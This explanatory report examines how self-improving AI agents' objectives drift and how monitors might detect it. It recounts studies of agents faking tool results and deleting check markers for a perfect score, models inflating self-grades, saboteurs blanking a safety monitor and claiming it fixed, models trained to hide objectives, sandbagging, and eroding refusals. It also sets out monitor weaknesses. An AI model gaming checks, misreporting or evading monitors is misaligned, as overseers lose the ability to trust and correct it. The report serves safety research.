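Here θ stands for the four components, τ for the record of what the agent did in a task, and r for the feedback it received. The function f turns these into the new components, θ′. Designers usually choose f to maximize the total score on tasks. Anything they want but do not score, such as refusing to write a virus, does not directly affect which changes are kept.

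Suppose the prime-number program used to find 100 primes an hour and now finds 60. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened in the program | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed objective | It spends part of each hour raising the counter | It can still find 100 primes, and its effort now goes towards some other result |
| Lost competence | A modification broke its fast test | It finds only 60 even when nothing else competes for its effort |
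| Badly specified task | Nobody told it that repeated primes do not count | It finds 100 again once the instructions are clear |
| Ordinary variance | This hour's candidates happened to include fewer primes | The number goes back up when the run is repeated |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A broken test could also make the counter a more attractive target, for example.

### A perfect score from a disabled check

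Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code. It starts with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

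After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. It also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages that was not used to develop it, while the original agent solved 14.2%. Much of the improvement was therefore real skill. Some modifications made agents worse, and the system discarded any agent that could no longer edit code, but these were failures of competence.

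When the model had a very long text to work from, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result without running the tool. In an example from *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, the agent logged successful software tests that it had never run. The log became part of the text it worked from, so it continued as if its code had passed. The false log is enough to explain this, without any change in the agent's objective.

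Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix the fault in itself. Their software put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that the model had imitated a tool call. Agents could earn one point for avoiding imitation and a second for also using tools in every call to the model. The researchers averaged the score over three programming tasks and ran the system for 150 rounds.

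Agent 96 scored 1.67 with partial but genuine solutions. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried measures such as removing imitated calls from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check found nothing even though the agent had not solved the problem.

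The edit left the scoring rule unchanged and corrupted the measurement instead, much as Eurisko's rule H59 did. It is less clear whether the agent was trying to cheat. A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which a programmer might make just to tidy up. However, Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left it visible, which is evidence against pure accident.

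Selection can also produce the same result without any intention to cheat. An agent that disables the check by mistake gets the top score, and top scorers are more likely to produce descendants. The researchers found the problem because the archive recorded every change.

### Models that grade themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent was not meant to influence its score. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, deliberately gave models that influence to see how training would affect their use of it.

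They first prove that cheating is the best policy under simple conditions. As with the hedonistic chess program, no policy can do better than one that earns the highest possible reward at every step. Suppose an inflated grade always earns a reward of 1, while honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. An agent that works honestly for one step loses at least 1 − *r* on average, however much it values future rewards. If *r* is 0.2, the average loss is at least 0.8.

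They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. There were three versions of the training:

- **Control:** an outside measure of accuracy determined the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward.
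- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's accuracy and reward were both about 0.20 in the Control version. In Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. The average grade on summaries exceeded the average accuracy by 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. Both of these versions used the same self-grading prompt, so the extra 0.37 came from letting the grade control the reward.

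The other 0.55 is harder to interpret. Africa and Ting call it overconfidence, but they measured accuracy with ROUGE, which counts how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so some of the gap may come from the metric rather than from overconfidence. In the Honest version, the models did not overrate themselves on arithmetic, which has clear answers.

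Low accuracy alone would not show that the objective had changed, since nothing in Selfgrade rewarded the model for learning to summarise. Mistral is better evidence, because it got about 75% of the arithmetic right in Selfgrade and still inflated its grades. So training had given it a tendency to award itself high marks, rather than simply removing its ability to do the task.

This learned objective differs from the intended one, but training followed the written reward throughout. The case resembles the original prime-number program, whose utility function read the counter from the start. Africa and Ting also tested only small models and a very simple way to cheat. They note that larger models might not cheat, or might cheat more subtly.

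### Worse results with the same objective

Bad notes alone can make an agent worse at its task. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested two methods by which an agent writes notes after each task and consults them later. Agent Workflow Memory keeps procedures that worked, while ReasoningBank keeps more general lessons from both successes and failures. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini and did web-browsing tasks such as finding a product in an online shop. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times and also tried the tasks in shuffled order.

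On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the best and worst runs of an agent without memory differed by 4.4 percentage points. With ReasoningBank the gap was 7.8 points, because early good or bad luck affected the agent's notes and, through them, later tasks. Across both methods and all the task groups, memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases.

The order of the tasks mattered too. The usual order in the WebArena benchmark begins with easier tasks. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain so small that it could be due to chance. In one shuffled order, the rate fell to 49.8%, below that of the agent without memory.

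When Ye and colleagues read the notes, they found mistakes that an outsider could easily take for new goals:

- Some notes recommended solving tasks through a programming interface. The agent could only use a browser, but nobody had told the part of the system that wrote the notes.
- Other notes advised asking the user for confirmation. No user was there to reply, so an agent could wait until its time ran out. From outside this would look like Eurisko's idle nights, but the agent had not adopted a rule against making errors.
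- A map site sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass. The agent then recorded the trick as a success and used it more and more often.

In the Haversine case, the agent was still trying to find the distance, but it had learned a poor shortcut from a few lucky results. This case looks most like drift because the shortcut spread from task to task.

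Ye and colleagues tested whether better information would help by giving the note-writing step the marking criteria, error messages from the websites and clearer instructions about what the agent could do. In the shuffled order above, the success rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7%. Across all the shuffled WebArena runs, the extra information recovered 31% of the lost performance. Poor specification therefore explains part of the decline. The cause of the rest is unknown, but a monitor that treated every five-point drop as a changed objective would still raise many false alarms.

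### Two studies of systems that do not improve themselves

Objectives can also appear to shift in systems that do not modify themselves. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to competing objectives over long tasks. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but every model drifted to some extent. The drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text, so it may have been a failure to keep following an instruction. The models' weights did not change, and a fresh start would remove the accumulated text.

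In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) did change the models' weights, but they chose the training data themselves. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. When the training examples instead presented the insecure code as a request for a computer security class, the bad behaviour did not spread to other subjects. The models still learned to write insecure code, so lost coding ability cannot explain the difference. Narrow training can therefore alter behaviour far outside its subject, which could also happen when an AI trains itself.

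### Refusals that wear away

Shao and colleagues looked for such side effects, which they call "misevolution," in systems that do improve themselves. They tested all four components of their agents.

The results for tools are the least informative about objectives. In 25 test cases, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the cases ended unsafely. There was no earlier, safer version of the agents for comparison, so the figure is evidence of carelessness but not of change. Agents also had to decide whether to adopt software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code. The most careful model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.28% of the time. It refused 69% of the time when its instructions included checking whether the software was safe, so much of the original failure came from a badly specified task.

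The tests of memory and workflow did compare agents before and after self-improvement. For memory, a coding agent worked through ordinary software problems three times and summarised its successful strategies. For workflow, a different system spent 20 rounds searching for the best way to organise its coding steps. Shao and colleagues then gave both agents 160 requests for malicious software. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

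| Component that changed | Outcome | Before | After | After, with a corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 159 | 87 | 107 |
| Memory | Harmful request succeeded | 1 | 33 | 21 |
| Workflow | Refused | 58 | 9 | 21 |
| Workflow | Harmful request succeeded | 87 | 133 | 124 |

The memory agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points. Ordinary variance probably does not explain the drop, because the repeated runs of Ye and colleagues never differed by much more than 10 points, although their tasks were different from the memory agent's. The corrective prompt, which instructed the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, restored some of the lost refusals, but not most of them. The partial recovery suggests that the agent had been applying its memories too literally.

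The workflow result is odd because the new workflow looked harmless. It produced three answers independently and then selected one. The selection step tended to favor detailed answers, and a detailed answer to a request for malware is more harmful than a vague one. In one case it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation. The system had become more likely to do what its designers did not want, even though the model's weights had not changed and no single step had a harmful purpose.

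Memory could also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was safe until around round 60, then became sharply less so. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings. The agent could still handle requests, so its objective seems to have changed. But ratings were also the feedback it had been given, so the task itself encouraged it to seek them. In this report's terms, the change was closer to corruption than to drift, because one incident set it off.

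The closest finding to the drift a monitor is meant to catch comes from models that train themselves. In the Absolute-Zero method, a model invents coding problems and tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check the answers, and the model's weights are updated based on the results. Shao and colleagues ran this for 200 steps on two versions of the Qwen2.5-7B model and tested them with harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses gradually declined. No one had approved this change, and the reward for solving problems did not reflect it. Shao and colleagues also saw safety decline when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it had started.

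Part of the decline in safety may instead reflect rising competence. Some of the models were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Such a model may seem safe because it rambles when asked for something harmful. If self-training teaches it to give useful answers, it will also answer harmful requests more usefully, and its safety score will fall. This cannot account for all the results, since safety also declined in a self-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions.

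A second self-trained system, SEAgent, operates a computer. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal information. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. Shao and colleagues describe this as forgetting. An agent that clicks on a phishing site may have lost the ability to recognise the danger. That explanation is less natural when the instruction is openly harmful, but the agent might have forgotten how to refuse without acquiring a new aim. One way to separate these possibilities would be to ask the agent whether an instruction is harmful before telling it to act. If it recognised the harm and still went ahead, the case for a changed objective would be much stronger.

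## How could the monitor notice that the objective has changed?

Asking an agent about harm is useful once somebody suspects that the agent has changed. A monitor has to come to suspect this by itself, usually after many harmless changes. It can compare the AI's stored code or weights with a saved copy, test the AI's behaviour on chosen cases, or read the activity inside the AI's model while the AI works.

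### Comparing the files with a saved copy

A monitor can compare files by their hashes instead of line by line. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever any part of the file does. This method takes little computation and detects even a single altered digit among billions of weights.

But a self-improving AI is supposed to change its code. The hash changes when the prime-number program installs a faster test and also when it adds the line that sets the counter to a million, so the monitor can't tell the two changes apart by the hash alone. Reading the new lines helps if the program is short. A language model, though, has no line that states its objective, and one round of training can slightly alter all of its weights.

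File comparison works better on parts that should not change, such as the reference objective or the scoring code. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Agent 114 got its perfect score by removing the markers from its logs, and a hash of the marker code would have exposed the edit. But this check could also raise a false alarm, because the honest Agent 96's lineage had worked on tool-use logging too.

Some faults don't change the files that the monitor compares. The customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds changed through its memory, so comparing its weights would not have revealed the change.

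### Rice's theorem

The monitor could instead check whether the new version does the same thing as the old one, regardless of how the code is written. No algorithm can do this for every pair of programs, which follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

The theorem concerns properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning the output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether it has the property. One such property is giving the same answers as the original test for primes. A procedure that could decide whether any two programs behave alike could also decide this property, so it cannot exist.

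The prime-number program shows why. Take any program Q that may or may not eventually stop, and write a new test that handles a number *n* as follows:

1. Run Q for *n* steps.
2. If Q has not stopped by then, test *n* honestly.
3. If Q has stopped, answer "prime".

If Q never stops, the new test always agrees with the correct one. If Q stops after 5,000 steps, the new test calls every number from 5,000 upwards prime. A checker that could always tell whether two tests are equivalent could therefore determine, for any program Q, whether it ever stops, which Turing proved impossible.

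*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same limit with an AI that contains a copy of its own verifier. The AI runs the verifier on itself and does the opposite of the verdict, so if the verdict is "aligned", it produces a misaligned output.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether its description has at most 100 states. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs or restricted classes of programs.

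Melo and colleagues give the example of a feed-forward neural network, which always finishes after a fixed amount of computation. If its input has *L* bits, a checker can try all 2 to the power *L* inputs, but with 80 bits and a billion trials per second, this would take about 38 million years. Other methods are faster in some cases, but no known method is fast in every case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for such networks.

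Melo and colleagues conclude that designers should build AIs from parts and operations already proved safe, and should make sure the AI always stops. The inputs also have to be limited, because even though the test for primes built from Q stops on every number, nobody can check it on infinitely many numbers.

Engineers can already prove equivalence in some restricted cases. When they compress a neural network to fit a small device, they want to know how closely it follows the original. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) describes a method that calculates how far the outputs of two similarly built networks can differ. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) studies pruned and retrained networks, and takes the network's confidence into account to obtain guarantees over large parts of the input space. Such proofs could suit an AI that makes small edits to a network,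 but they would be harder to apply to an AI that redesigns itself.

When proof is not possible, a monitor can require statistical evidence. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) let a system adopt a change only if fresh tests support it strongly enough. They limit the chance of *ever* accepting a change that is not an improvement by dividing a fixed amount of risk among all the changes. For example, a system with a total risk of 5% could allow 2.5% for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each change after that. The sum never exceeds 5%, however long the system runs.

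This avoids the problem with a fixed miss rate, which eventually lets a bad change through. But the tests get stricter. The tenth change in the example is allowed a risk of only 0.005%, so it needs far more evidence, and the system will reject many real improvements. The guarantee also covers only the measure that the designers specify. If that measure is the counter, the line that sets it to a million will pass easily.

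### Which cases, and which version?

The value of statistical evidence depends on which cases the monitor tests. Suppose the prime-number program has drifted to the Fermat test with base 2 alone. Below a million, this test wrongly accepts 245 composite numbers as prime. If the monitor compared it with the exact test on 1,000 random numbers in that range, it would miss all 245 in 78% of attempts. A monitor programmed with some number theory would test 341, which is one of the 245, and find the fault at once.

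If *n* random cases show no disagreement, the monitor can be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 cases that limit is 0.3%, which is too high to rule out the drifted test, since it is wrong on only 0.02% of the numbers. Errors that are rare in a random sample can still be common in use. For example, a program that earned a point for every number it accepted could search for the 245 numbers the test gets wrong.

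The monitor must also decide which earlier version to use for comparison. Suppose each version agrees with its predecessor on 99% of relevant decisions, so every comparison between neighbours looks reassuring. If the disagreements fall at random and never cancel, meaning that no later version returns to an original decision, then agreement with the original after 100 versions is:

0.99 to the power 100 ≈ 37%

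A monitor that tested against the original would have seen agreement fall below 95% at the sixth version.

Suppose each of 100 successive versions changes 1% of the previous version's decisions. If the changes fall at random, the last version will agree with the original on about 37% of decisions. If they always fall on the same 1%, agreement will still be 99%, and if each version changes a different 1%, it will be zero. Comparing each version with the previous one would show 99% agreement in all three cases, so the monitor has to keep the original and compare each new version with it.

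The original version of the AI is also an imperfect standard because it lacks the later improvements. Version 100 may disagree with version 1 only because it can test numbers that were too large for version 1. The monitor therefore needs cases in which a different decision indicates a different objective rather than greater ability, and it needs to know which interpretation of the objective to test against.

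### A goal-drift index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, do compare each version with the first. Their Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of four differences between an AI's present answers and its original ones:

| Component | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The spread of embeddings over many answers | 0.29 |
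| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code | 0.21 |
| Lexical | How often each word or word fragment occurs | 0.12 |

They tested it with the language model Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, split equally among programming, mathematics and truthfulness (questions that invite common misconceptions). In each of up to 20 cycles, the system used feedback on the model's last answer to prompt it for a better one. It stopped if the index rose above 0.44 or another safeguard was triggered. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, and from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35.

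The index measures change in the text of the answers, and a changed objective is only one possible cause of such change. If a model replaces a short wrong solution with a correct one twice as long, the structural component gives the difference in length the maximum score. Yet the index will hardly move if a model writes "refuse the refund" where it used to write "approve the refund" and leaves the rest of a long message alone. In the truthfulness tasks, Sahoo and colleagues counted 170 violations of their rules, including 91 fabrications, while the index averaged 0.354, well under the threshold.

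The experiment gives little evidence that the index would detect corruption. Sahoo and colleagues set its weights and thresholds using human judgements of drift on 18 tasks, but they did not plant a changed objective to test whether the index would detect it. They expect that a system without safeguards would drift more, but they did not run one. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot reveal a fault already present in the first version, and that a system designed to evade the index might succeed.

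### Finding an objective that a model hides

To test whether auditors can find a bad objective, researchers have to plant one, so that they know the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, and to hide that it was doing so. This objective was a form of wireheading, since the model aimed to exploit the reward models' biases instead of giving good answers. Four human teams then investigated the model.

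Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 such biases, for example that scorers like answers that recommend a film or encourage the user to vote. They then rewarded it for exploiting all but five of the biases. The model exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

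Finally, they trained the model not to admit any of this. Before this step, an automated questioner often got the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards it almost never succeeded, even when it knew the objective. Two indirect methods also failed, one that had the model write the user's side of the conversation and one that had it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. In the original game, the second method had revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples.

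The model's internal activity was more revealing. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into features that people can try to interpret, and found one feature that became active whenever the model exploited a bias. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, and the researchers did not know whether an auditor who found it would have guessed the objective.

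These audits take skilled people a long time. A monitor agent would have to do the work by itself, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents built for parts of it:

- An investigator with access to chat, training data and internal features found the hidden objective of Marks and colleagues' model 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.
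- An agent that designs behavioural tests built ones that could tell models with a specified fault from models without it in 88% of runs.
- An agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts.

Anthropic had also used the auditing game to develop the investigator, so its score there may overstate its ability. A commenter on the post noted that the agents had failed to find two of the more dangerous behaviours, which were doing deliberately weak work on research and writing answers to fit particular tests.

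In a later and larger trial called *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. They ran an investigator agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which had a second model generate many varied prompts, raised this above 50%.

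One of the models gave only enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning did not expose this, because the investigator had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee. When the tool had the model write messages as the user, some of them began by mentioning a job at Anthropic. The investigator sent these messages back to the model and saw that it treated Anthropic employees differently.

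Tools that read a model's internal activity helped mainly with the easier targets, although one of them raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one group of models. Investigators often used a good tool too little or failed to recognise the evidence it produced.

The success rates in this trial overstate how well a monitor would do, because the investigator could submit up to ten guesses and every model had a hidden problem. A real monitor would mostly examine versions with nothing wrong, so its false alarm rate also matters.

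In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made its detection functions return nothing and reported that the monitor was fixed. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a human auditor then correctly identified all five models within two hours.

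The agent's own reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1, the average is 1.09, which looks harmless. The human auditor succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, and a monitor should likewise look at its worst cases.

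Even so, these saboteurs were easy to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had auditors look for models that deliberately underperform under certain conditions. The auditors could not reliably identify them using behavioural tests, internal evidence or further training.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A monitor that reads internal activity does not have to wait for the AI to misbehave during a test. For each piece of text, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in these numbers that correspond to character traits, and called them persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the calculation as a difference between two averages:

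*v* = average activations when the model shows the trait − average activations when it suppresses the trait

This example uses two numbers, though real activations contain thousands. Suppose the model's activations average (5, 2) when it flatters the user and (1, 2) when it avoids flattery. The persona vector is the difference, (4, 0). On a fixed set of neutral questions, the original version averages (1.5, 3) and a later version averages (3, 3.5). The later version has moved 1.5 units towards flattery, more than a third of the distance between the non-flattering and flattering averages. Its second number has also changed, but this doesn't affect the flattery measurement because the persona vector's second number is 0.

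According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that such vectors predict how narrow training will shift a model's personality. For example, the models that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in other contexts, and the training had moved them along a direction that researchers label "evil". Shifting a model's activations in that direction produces the bad behaviour, and shifting them the opposite way suppresses it, so the direction has a causal effect on the behaviour.

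A monitor can measure only the traits it has vectors for. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) covers four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. None of them corresponds to counting primes honestly, and a model could abandon its task without becoming ruder or more malicious.

One vector may also measure several traits. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) presents evidence that persona vectors partly overlap with a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. If a later version moved along the vector for flattery, the monitor could not be sure that its tendency to flatter had changed.

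It is also unclear how long a vector stays valid as the AI modifies itself. *Tracing Persona Vectors* found that the vectors stayed informative across successive stages of a model's training. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which used such vectors to map many more traits, leaves open whether its map would still hold after further training. If an AI builds a successor with a different number of activations, the old vector no longer fits, and the monitor has to derive a new one from the system it is supposed to check.

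Activations also don't cover the whole agent. Shao and colleagues' workflow agent became less safe because of a step that chose among three answers. A monitor that examined the activations behind each answer separately could have missed the effect of that choice.

### Failures that agents do not report

The monitor's job would be easier if a self-improving AI raised the alarm itself. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether AI agents write checks that do this. The agents wrote programs for five kinds of task and improved them over several rounds. Some formats also required the agents to write checks on what the program relied on. The programs then ran without the agents while the researchers changed the environment, always in a way that left the task possible. The researchers counted a program as failed if it lost more than half of its performance, and looked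 at whether anything raised an alarm.

The researchers compared the agents' own checks with three outside detectors. A success rule simply raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half the usual level. A general monitor learned the normal range of many recorded quantities from 20 ordinary runs. The researchers also asked the agents to write a separate monitor once the program was finished, and in Seaquest, an arcade game, these monitors missed 25% of failures. For programs written by the coding agent Codex, the agents' own checks, the success rule and the general monitor missed these shares of failures:

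| Task | Failures | Agent's own checks | Success rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Managing the capacity of an online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld (daily reports from app data) | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then made the divers swim away, so the submarine never reached one and the program had nothing to check. Rescues fell to zero, and the program raised no alarm.

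The agents could fix most of these failures. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld. It had not repaired them earlier because nothing had prompted a call to it.

Clearer instructions helped the strongest agent. After the researchers told Codex that it would be called back only if a check failed, its new programs missed 6% of failures in Seaquest instead of 69%, and none in AppWorld instead of 95%. Three other models still missed 84% to 100% in AppWorld. Asking for broad coverage produced monitors that raised false alarms in 99.8% of unchanged Seaquest games.

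These programs failed because their surroundings changed, not their objectives, so the miss rates do not directly apply to corruption. A corrupted AI might also have a reason to keep its checks from raising alarms. But the comparison between detectors is relevant to any monitor. In the cases in Seaquest, Kangaroo and the online service where something had changed but the program still worked, the general monitor also raised alarms 52% to 69% of the time, compared with at most 11% for the success rule. The success rule was better at separating harmful changes from harmless ones because it measured the result that mattered.

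An equivalent check for the prime-number program would be to count the new primes on the list each hour and test them again. If the program stopped searching and set its counter to a million, the hourly count of new primes would drop to zero. In AppWorld, however, the program could not observe whether its report was correct, and many real objectives are like that.

### When most alarms are false

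Even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if corruption is rare. Suppose 1 change in 1,000 is corrupt, and the monitor catches 99% of corrupt changes and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 changes:

| | Changes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 100 | 99 |
| Good | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms (about 9%) are real, compared with half in the earlier example, where 1 change in 100 was bad. A monitor that automatically reversed every flagged change would undo about ten good changes for each bad one.

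Current detectors may do worse than this. When Cao and colleagues gave Codex the records of Seaquest games, Codex judged the program to be failing in 94% of the games where it was failing and in 9% of the games with harmless changes. If a monitor flagged 94% of corrupt changes and 9% of good ones, about 1% of its alarms would be real.

A second check on the flagged changes can remove most of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the 99% monitor and its errors are independent of the monitor's, it confirms 98 of the 99 corrupt changes and only 10 of the 999 good ones, so 91% of the remaining alarms are real. If it misjudges the same changes as the monitor, it confirms all 1,098 alarms, and still only 9% of them are real.

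## What fixes the meaning of the original objective?

When an alarm is real, the monitor must decide what to restore. The seemingly obvious choice, a saved copy of the utility function, preserves only symbols, and what those symbols do depends on the system that runs them.

Suppose the designers wrote the prime-number program in version 2 of the programming language Python. To test whether *d* divides *n*, the program divides *n* by *d*, multiplies the result by *d*, and checks whether it gets *n* back. In Python 2, dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction, so 7 / 2 gives 3, and 3 × 2 gives 6. The test correctly shows that 2 does not divide 7. In Python 3, 7 / 2 gives 3.5, and 3.5 × 2 gives 7. If the program upgrades itself to Python 3, the test will wrongly count 2 as a divisor of every whole number of up to 15 digits, and the program will reject every prime in that range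 except 2. The text of its utility function has not changed, so the hash still matches, and a monitor that restored the saved copy would change nothing.

### Four possible standards

The monitor could take its standard from the code, the written instruction, the AI's past behaviour or the designers' intentions. Each has its own weakness:

| Standard | For the prime-number program | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
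| Code | The saved utility function | It preserves the designers' mistakes. The original function read the counter, so restoring it would reward a false million again. |
| Written instruction | "Find as many prime numbers as possible" | It leaves questions open, such as whether finding 7 twice earns two points. |
| Past behaviour | A record of the numbers the program accepted and rejected | It includes old errors and covers only numbers that have already come up. |
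| Designers' intentions | What the designers wanted the primes for | Nobody can read them directly, and the designers may never have thought about some cases. |

All four usually agree, but even a small bug can make them disagree. Suppose the original program skipped even numbers to save time, so it never counted 2, and a later version does. The later version is wrong according to the code and past behaviour, but right according to the instruction, because 2 is a prime. The designers might welcome the change if they are compiling a complete table of primes, or not care if they need large primes for encryption.

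The intended objective is by definition what the designers meant, so their intentions decide such cases. The other three standards are evidence of those intentions. A monitor has to rely on this evidence because it can store code, text and records, but not intentions.

### A faster test that is occasionally wrong

Now suppose the program replaces its exact test with one that the computer scientists Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed in the 1970s. If *p* is prime and a number's square leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*, the number itself must leave remainder 1 or *p* − 1. The test picks a random base and looks for a violation of this rule.

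Take 341, the composite number that passed the drifted program's Fermat test. With base 2, the Miller–Rabin test works as follows:

1. Subtract 1 from 341 and halve the result until it is odd: 340, 170, 85.
2. Divide 2 to the power 85 by 341. The remainder is 32.
3. Square 32. The result is 1,024, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 341.
4. Since 32 is neither 1 nor 340, conclude that 341 is not prime.

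A composite number can still pass the test with some bases, but Rabin proved that it passes with at most a quarter of the possible bases. The chance that a given composite number passes with 20 independent random bases is therefore less than one in a trillion.

A monitor that relied on the code would restore the exact test, while one that relied on past behaviour would almost certainly detect no difference. The designers would probably be pleased with the replacement, since encryption software routinely uses tests like it to choose large primes.

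Whether the objective has changed depends on the role the test plays. If the program's utility function counts primes, the test only supplies evidence, and a composite number on the list is an error that the program has reason to correct. If the function counts whatever the test accepts, the test defines success, and that composite number earns a point. The two programs could contain the same test and produce the same list for years, but they would behave differently if they could choose the test's bases. The second program could then always use base 2 and, as with the Fermat test, collect the composite numbers that pass, such as 2,047 (23 × 89). Rabin's guarantee would no longer apply, because it holds only for random bases.

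### A rule that fits every number so far

In another modification, the program stores a table of the 168 primes below 1,000 and accepts a number if no prime in the table, other than the number itself, divides it. This rule gives the right answer for every number up to 1,018,080, because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. It fails at 1,018,081, which is the square of 1,009, the first prime missing from the table. Near a trillion, more than half of the numbers it accepts are composite.

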